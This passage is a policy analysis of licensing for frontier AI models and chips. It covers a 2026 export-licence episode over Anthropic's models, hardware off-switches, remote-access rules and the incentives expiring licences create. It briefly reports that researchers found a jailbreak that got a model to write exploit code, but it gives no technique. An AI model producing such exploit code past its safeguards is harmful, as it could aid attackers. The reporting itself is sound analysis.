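*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of security blocks across each chip. Each would check the license independently, so an owner who disabled one would still have to disable the rest. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari contrasts this with FlexHEGs, whose single guard processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. The extra blocks make it harder for an owner to evade the license, but they don't protect the owner from the authority, because every block would still depend on the same regulator's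 signature.

Requiring several signatures addresses that fear more directly, as do baseline rules that stay in force if a license lapses. O'Gara and colleagues still worry that regulators with too much power over chips could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. Aarne and Petrie concede that licenses for individual devices are easier to abuse than general rules, because an official could single out one user. They would write limits into national law and let any one of several major states license a chip, so it could be disabled only if all of them refused.

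They see a worse danger between rival states. A government that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign licenses for everyone else's, shutting down its rivals' data centers while its own kept running. Partly for this reason, they think that an agreement in which chips only prove how their owners use them would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. Nobody could then shut down another state's chips by withholding a signature, but an authority that caught a violator would have to stop it by other means.

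## What licenses does frontier AI face now, and do any expire?

No US federal statute requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a frontier model. In June 2026, though, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The requirement had no end date, and the department withdrew it 18 days later. Since August the government has had a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which it calls voluntary and has not published. Licenses to export AI chips do expire, usually after four years.

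### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an executive order that appeared to rule out licensing. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directed officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency would test models' hacking abilities, and its director would decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose them. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

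That disclaimer stopped officials from using the order itself as a legal basis for licensing, but a later clause left intact every power that agencies already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's wide powers over exports.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was released to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one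 case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that it now needs an export license for a stated item. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for a license before giving either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

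The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

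Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the release and approved it. If so, the government changed its mind in three days, presumably because of the Amazon report.

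More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. They asked what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted, what evidence the department had relied on, and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A company facing an ordinary license renewal would know most of this in advance.

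Anthropic's staff met with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public model, but it became available again while the public model remained unavailable, because the government knew who would be using it.

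On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick ended the dispute by removing the license requirement, first for some users and then for all, so he never had to decide how long a license should last.

### What the government gained and what others lost

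Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also announced commitments to the government:

- early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff, and a significant amount of computing power, for joint research and government testing;
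- help with a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic says its commitments partly reflect nearly two years of earlier work with the government on testing before release. The commitments have no end date. Since Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, the government has no license it could refuse to renew if Anthropic broke them, though it can still send another letter.

That is a strong threat. The June letter took effect within hours and cut off a hosted model, whose answers the company could not stockpile for its customers. It came a few weeks after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, at a valuation above $900 billion. An expiring license would have given the government less power in one respect, because the government would have had to wait for the expiry date.

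The security gain is less clear. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from models that stayed online. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

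The dispute was partly about the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. A regulator could write such a score into a license as the test for renewal or revocation. Without one, a developer can't know which jailbreak will lead a regulator to withdraw its permission.

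Users had Fable 5 for three days, then lost the models for almost three weeks. Legion LegalTech, a small company that had built its product on Fable 5, said that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Allied governments and companies lost a tool for defending their networks. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that the sudden withdrawal had stunted their cyber capabilities.

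After Fable 5 returned, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to an older model. Some users complained that it refused basic biology questions. By September, Anthropic had loosened the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

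*Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts a larger response because countries that see Washington restrict access to the best models have a strong incentive to develop their own or find a less restrictive supplier. This is plausible, but an interruption of under three weeks is a much weaker incentive than the American decision in 1974 to stop taking new orders for enriched uranium, and its effect on investment will take years to appear.

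### Is using a hosted model an "export"?

Export law gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology that leave the country. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server controlled by Anthropic or a cloud provider. The lawfulness of the letter of 12 June depends on whether this counts as an export.

If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, U.S. export law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a "deemed export". This applies only if the company has "released" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not release the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology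 is not a release.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

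One of the government's two possible replies is that distillation, or training a new model on Fable 5's answers, transfers the technology bit by bit. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Companies ship programs as object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Engineers can recover the source code from it with effort, yet the deemed export rules expressly exclude object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

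Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that the answers are themselves technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if they help someone use controlled attack tools. This seems to me the government's better argument in principle, but it fits the June letter badly.

Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including for harmless uses, and did not identify which controlled items their answers would help people develop or use.

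The department would have had a firmer basis for controlling the weights, since a file of weights is the technology itself. But customers never receive that file, so a rule on weights would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein observes that these employees include some of the people who would have to fix the flaw.

Lutnick also required a license for users in every country, relying on a provision about military intelligence services in only a few countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for this. They thought the letter had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but could not say which controlled goods the models were supposedly needed for.

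Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and interfered with Legion's contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from the president's emergency economic powers. Legion dropped the suit once it had the model back, its law firm reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never ruled on whether access is an export.

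This legal uncertainty helps the government. A developer that receives a similar letter might well win in court, but it would have to keep its model offline during the case unless a judge suspended the letter. Anthropic chose to negotiate and had its models back in less time than most courts take to schedule a hearing. The usual judicial review does not apply to export controls, so a challenger would have to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

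### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody has published

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, 12 days after the launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had no license to apply for and, as far as anyone has reported, had received no is-informed letter.

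In early August the administration finished the framework Trump ordered in June, but declined to make it public. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the fullest argument that the result is licensing in all but name. Conner argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. Developers may decline to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

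Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to confirming this at a House hearing in July. When a Democratic member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

This arrangement still differs from a license because, under the June order, a developer may legally release a model without asking, and the government has to act to stop it. That helps the developer if officials are slow or indifferent. But a developer that agrees to wait gives up the right to be given reasons and to appeal, which export license applicants have.

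Conner worries more about favoritism. An official working from secret rules could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give only one political party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, but Anthropic had reason to suspect something similar. In February the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

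Courts have since split over the Pentagon's designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and in September an appeals court upheld another, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The dispute resembles the one over ABC's broadcast licenses, in which a judge also found that officials had probably used a regulatory power to punish speech.

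The administration denies that it singled anyone out. When a member of the House committee asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. He conceded that no other department had reviewed the letter, but said none had to. Ordinary license applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters need not.

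OpenAI also had to delay its launch despite being on better terms with the administration, which gives Kessler some support. Even Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but secrecy makes it impossible to tell. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recommended that the department publish the threat it was worried about and the steps that would remove it. Doing so would have eased much of the suspicion with little downside. Some secrecy about jailbreaks is reasonable because a detailed account would help attackers, but the criteria for approving a model are less sensitive.

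The June order describes a single government review, before release. Passing it gives a developer nothing that expires, so if officials discover a danger six months later, they will need to persuade the developer to act or send another letter. A short-term license would require another review when it expired. It would also give officials a regular opportunity to favor or punish a company.

### Licenses for AI chips

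Chip export licenses have a clearer legal basis than the June letter because the chips physically leave the country. The rules for these licenses changed repeatedly in 2026.

In January the government reopened sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licenses with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

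*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

The license gives Washington limited influence over what happens next. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can check whether buyers meet the conditions once the chips are in China, where a buyer can resell them or hide behind a shell company. The Chinese government has also been restricting purchases itself, which weakens any American threat to stop selling. It reportedly approved foreign chips selectively, made some purchases conditional on buying Chinese chips too, and warned companies against buying foreign ones unless they had to.

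A Chinese developer doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them in another country. On 19 November 2026, BIS closed part of this route. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it explained that the rule would keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

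Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

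That is a small cluster for frontier AI. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could try to rent just under the limit at each of many data centers, since BIS counts data centers together only if their operators link them to share work. Tang and Tran report that experts in their working group expected this problem. The experts reasoned that if a developer can split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower than the size of job the government wants to catch.

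The rule avoids the legal dispute of June because BIS attached the condition to the shipment of the chip, which is plainly an export, and did not declare that renting a chip over a network is one. The condition also continues to apply after the chip is sold, so an operator that starts serving Chinese customers years later may need a license then, even if it had no part in the original sale. This lets a regulator review a change of use without waiting for a license to expire.

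Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". The government cannot easily take back the chips they already have, so it threatens to restrict new ones. The threat will matter far more to a growing cloud company than to one that has bought all the chips it needs.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. By contrast, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 10 July lets the United Arab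 Emirates' government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license.

BIS can choose a term shorter than the usual four years, as it did for the Korean chip factories. A license to ship chips matters only until the last chip has shipped. A license for a data center to keep serving Chinese customers would matter for longer. If BIS granted one for four years in February 2027, it would come up for renewal in early 2031, when chips bought in 2026 would be near the end of a typical five-year working life.

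The rules last a much shorter time than the licenses. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights in January 2025. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May and formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights. In between, BIS eased sales to China and the Emirates. A cloud company in Southeast Asia planning a data center has more reason to worry about the next rule than about its license expiring. The government also no longer has a standing license requirement for model weights, the item that export law fits best. To control them, it would have to write a new rule or send another letter.

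### What Congress might do instead

Most commentators on the June episode, including some who want more control of AI and some who want less, think Congress should establish a proper procedure instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed one in an essay that month, days before the letter arrived. He wrote that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, and that the law should protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

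Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. Conner describes two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Unlike an expiring license, a temporary restriction lets the developer carry on when it ends, so the government has to make its case again to extend it. If the agency is slow, the public loses some protection, whereas under an expiring license the developer would lose its business.

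A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also prohibit systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. No authority could license either kind. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

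The pause would last until a working agency opened, with no fixed end date. If Congress underfunded the agency or the Senate never confirmed its head, the pause could last indefinitely. The summary includes no term for the approvals that would follow, but the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, which makes an expiry date less necessary. Developers could also dispute for years what the pause covers, since an official might reasonably argue that the strongest models of late 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks.

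Anthropic's own draft bill is at the other end of the range, because a developer would need no permission. The company circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The June letter would almost certainly have failed, because the whole burden of proof would have been on the government. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

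Amodei asked for more in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Conner's temporary restriction, the waiting period would lift a limit on the developer when it expired.

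Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving an industry's leading companies. The charge has some force, because compliance costs do not fall for smaller companies. If testing and evaluators cost $100m a year, a developer earning $2bn would spend 5% of its income on them and one earning $200m would spend half. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the same concern about government review in general, which could let only a small number of models through.

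In its account of the June episode, Anthropic answers that the rules should be strong, written into law and the same for every frontier developer. This meets only part of the objection, because equal rules do not remove the advantage of size. A better reply is that Amodei's rules would apply to frontier developers, and few companies with an income of $200m are among them. The waiting period would also burden the leader most, since only a company with a much stronger model has to wait. But a threshold that covers only the leaders today will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper unless someone keeps raising it, and the leaders would have good reason to lobby against any increase.

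## Would expiring AI licenses cause hoarding and racing?

Expiring licenses would probably cause some hoarding and some racing. How much depends on what the license covers and how likely licensees think they are to be refused renewal. No government has put an expiring license on a frontier model, so the evidence on hoarding comes from companies that feared losing access to AI chips or low tariffs. Arguments about whether expiring licenses would cause racing rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

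### How much stock is worth holding

A buyer who might lose its supply has to decide how many months of stock to keep. Each extra month of stock costs money to finance and store. It pays off only if the supply stops for longer than the rest of the stock lasts, and then it saves the buyer a month's stoppage. The buyer should therefore add stock until

chance of an interruption longer than the stock = cost of holding a month's stock ÷ cost of a month's stoppage

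Take a factory that loses $1m for each month it stands idle and pays $20,000 to hold a month's supply of magnets. The ratio is 0.02, so it should add stock until the chance of running out is 2%. Assume that interruptions last 1.5 months on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which about half of the interruptions still going at the start of any month end during it. If p is the chance of an interruption at renewal, then

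months of stock = 1.5 × ln(p ÷ 0.02)

The table gives the result for several values of p. The last column assumes that the authority then refuses the factory one six-month license.

| Chance of interruption | Stock worth holding (months) | Months idle after a six-month refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 1.9 |

When an authority convinces licensees that it may refuse renewal, they stockpile, which makes each refusal hurt less. A factory that saw a 30% chance of a six-month interruption would stockpile enough to lose less than a third of those six months. To build that stock during a six-month license, it would have to buy 68% more than it used, compared with 9% more under a four-year license.

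A factory that expected a refusal to last the full six months would hold more stock. It could hold six months of stock for $120,000 and avoid $6m of losses, so a six-month refusal would not hurt it. If the refusal is permanent, the stock only postpones the loss. At the 20% discount rate used earlier for an AI developer, a four-month delay reduces the present value of the licensee's lost profits by only about 6%. The delay matters more if it gives the licensee time to find another supplier.

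The formula assumes the buyer cannot change the chance of interruption. But if the authority refuses renewal only to licensees who break clear rules, a careful company has little reason to hoard, and a company planning a violation has the most. An unexplained jump in purchases before a renewal date might then be a useful warning of a violation.

American trade with China in the 1990s shows that even a small chance of non-renewal can shift purchases. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States renewed its low tariffs on Chinese goods one year at a time. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that imports rose before each decision and fell after renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, so a threatened increase of 30 percentage points would have moved trade by about 19%. Traders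 behaved as if the yearly chance of non-renewal was about 3.2%. With the cost ratio assumed above, that chance of a cutoff would justify about three weeks of stock.

### AI chips

Magnets and reactor fuel get used up, but a data center keeps using the chips it has for years, so an interruption in supply slows its growth. Buying chips early is also cheap for a company with the power and buildings to run them, because the chips start earning money as soon as the company switches them on. A Chinese technology executive explained the reasoning in a Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished: "it wasn't banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?"

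Chinese companies have bought chips ahead of American export controls several times. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four of them had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the following year. The United States tightened the controls that October, and Fortune (2023) cited a report that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of planned deliveries. An order gave buyers little protection if the chips had not yet shipped.

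They did better with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's version since early that year, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The United States restricted its sale to China that December. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its own AI chips.

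The largest rush was for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024, for around $12 billion (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million more, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* put Chinese companies' orders in the first three months at $16 billion or more. In April the US government began requiring a license for the H20. By then Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth, and it expected a $5.5 billion charge for the quarter.

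Fear of a ban was only one motive. Chinese demand for computing power had jumped after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, and Tencent built DeepSeek's technology into its WeChat app in February. But the three companies had started preparing for a ban in 2024, and their request for a year's supply within a few months is hard to explain by demand alone. They also looked for chips outside China, while Chinese data center companies sped up their testing of domestic ones such as Huawei's. An executive at one supplier described the buyers as "very calm" after the ban and still planning to build more data centers that year.

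A stockpile that covers a year at current usage will run out sooner if a company's needs are growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If a company's needs grew that fast, a stock equal to its last twelve months of purchases would last about six months. The company would also lose money every month it left chips in a warehouse, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

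### Sales after the controls

After Washington reopened sales of the more powerful H200 in 2026, it approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but this time Beijing held back the chips. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries under case-by-case import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Their American licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips each, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

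By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt.

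In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker card that needs no license, for over $35 billion. Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of these orders (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*), or roughly $2–4 billion worth. Buyers who expect a seller to ration a product often order more than they want, so orders probably exaggerate both hoarding and real demand, and deliveries are better evidence.

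None of these buyers had a license with an expiry date. They were guessing when Washington would act, and some guessed too late. With an expiring license, everyone would know the date in advance, which makes hoarding easier to plan. Buyers of the H20 also faced no quantity limit before April 2025.

### Model weights and hosted access

Model weights fit on a few storage drives, cost almost nothing to keep, and never get used up, so the stockpiling formula sets no limit. Any customer allowed to download the weights will have them before the license expires. A one-month license gives a customer the same file as a ten-year license, but without the later updates.

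A model's weights lose value as better models appear. By Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. By that measure, an authority that recalled frontier weights would be withholding hacking ability that anyone could download about half a year later. A recall might still be worthwhile, since six months gives defenders time to repair software, but a 12-month license would outlast most of the weights' advantage.

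Customers can stockpile very little hosted access, so most would prepare for a lapse by arranging a second provider, as some of Anthropic's customers wanted to do after the interruption in June. That also weakens the authority's leverage over the provider, because customers with a backup leave sooner.

Distillation is the more serious kind of storage. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) explains that it can produce a comparable model with a fraction of the computing. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, which performs about as well. Egan says people widely believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or informal conversations in Silicon Valley.

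A customer who feared non-renewal could stockpile a model's answers in the last weeks of a license, and the cost would deter few. Ten million answers averaging 1,000 tokens (word fragments) would cost $250,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. But the provider, unlike a chip seller, sees every request and can slow or cut off an account that suddenly sends millions.

### How fast a fixed allowance ages

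An authority could limit hoarding by licensing a fixed amount of computing power, but that allowance would soon be the wrong size. If the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months, then

share remaining = 2^(−months ÷ 9)

Here "share" means the allowance compared with the chips the industry sells each quarter, starting at 100% on the day the authority sets it.

| Months since the authority set the allowance | Share remaining |
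|---|---|
| 6 | 63% |
| 12 | 40% |
| 24 | 16% |
| 48 | 2.5% |

A company with a fixed four-year allowance would therefore fall far behind its competitors. It would also have a reason to buy the whole allowance at the start, since it could use chips bought in the first year for three years longer than chips bought in the last.

Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI estimates that it was about sixfold in 2023 and has been about 2.5-fold a year since, with statistically weak evidence of a further decline. Even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, a four-year-old allowance would have shrunk to about 6% of its original share.

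Limits on a single cluster would become outdated faster. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A limit set at that level would have been about a ninth of the largest data center's computing power 22 months later.

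A fixed allowance also becomes more dangerous over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. Egan cites research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after an authority licensed a training run of 10^26 operations, a run of the same size could produce a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10^26. The allowance would by then be both too small for the licensee to compete and too large to be safe, and a renewal would at least force the licensee and the regulator to settle on a new one.

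### Moving a training run forward

Suppose an authority grants a developer a 12-month training license, and the developer plans to start a three-month frontier run in month 15. The developer can keep to that plan only if the authority renews the license in month 12. If it fears a refusal, it can move the run earlier so that it finishes on the last day of the license.

| Months | Original plan | Rushed plan |
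|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Prepare data and run small experiments | The same |
| 9–12 | Test smaller models for dangerous abilities | Full training run |
| 12 | License expires, authority decides on renewal | Run finishes, license expires, authority decides on renewal |
| 12–15 | Improve security and fix problems found in tests | Test the finished model |
| 15–18 | Full training run | Next run, if licensed |

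Under the rushed plan, the developer starts the training run six months early and loses the six months it had set aside for testing and repairs. By the time the authority decides on renewal, the developer has already built a model that the authority might have wanted to prevent.

Rushing has a price for the developer too. If its computing power grows at the same rate as the industry's, it will have about 37% less in month 9 than in month 15. As a crude measure, assume that the model's value falls in proportion. The developer should then rush only if

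chance of refusal > share of the model's value lost by rushing

In this example, the developer would start early only if it saw more than a 37% chance of refusal. A run planned for month 11 would have to start only two months early to finish in time and would lose about 14% of its value, so even a modest risk of refusal could justify starting early. The pressure to do so would be strongest for runs that would otherwise just miss the deadline, and a shorter license term would put more runs in that position.

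A developer's reason to rush depends on what it keeps if renewal is refused. If the license covers only training, the developer can go on selling the finished model. If it also covers running the model, a refusal in month 12 makes the rushed model unusable, so the developer has little reason to hurry. It also has little reason to hurry if the authority would count a rushed run against it at renewal.

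The damage could spread to developers with no deadline. A competitor that planned to release a model in month 18 might see a rival finish one in month 12 and cut its own testing to catch up.

### Cutting tests before renewal

A renewal date can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. Suppose a developer earns $2bn a year under a license with ten weeks left, and could run a voluntary four-week safety test. The test has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious flaw, which would take eight weeks to repair. If the authority won't renew the license with a known flaw, finding one would leave the developer unlicensed for two weeks and cost it about $77m in income. The expected loss from running the test is therefore about $15m, plus the price of the test. A developer that skips the test loses nothing at renewal unless the authority asks for the results.

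Developers could avoid the problem by testing earlier, and many would. But they change their models often, and a change made late in the term leaves no time for a long test. They would probably skip the open-ended investigations that no regulator has thought to require, which are the most likely to find a new danger. A developer can't skip a test the authority requires, but it still has a reason to choose the easiest version and stop once the model passes.

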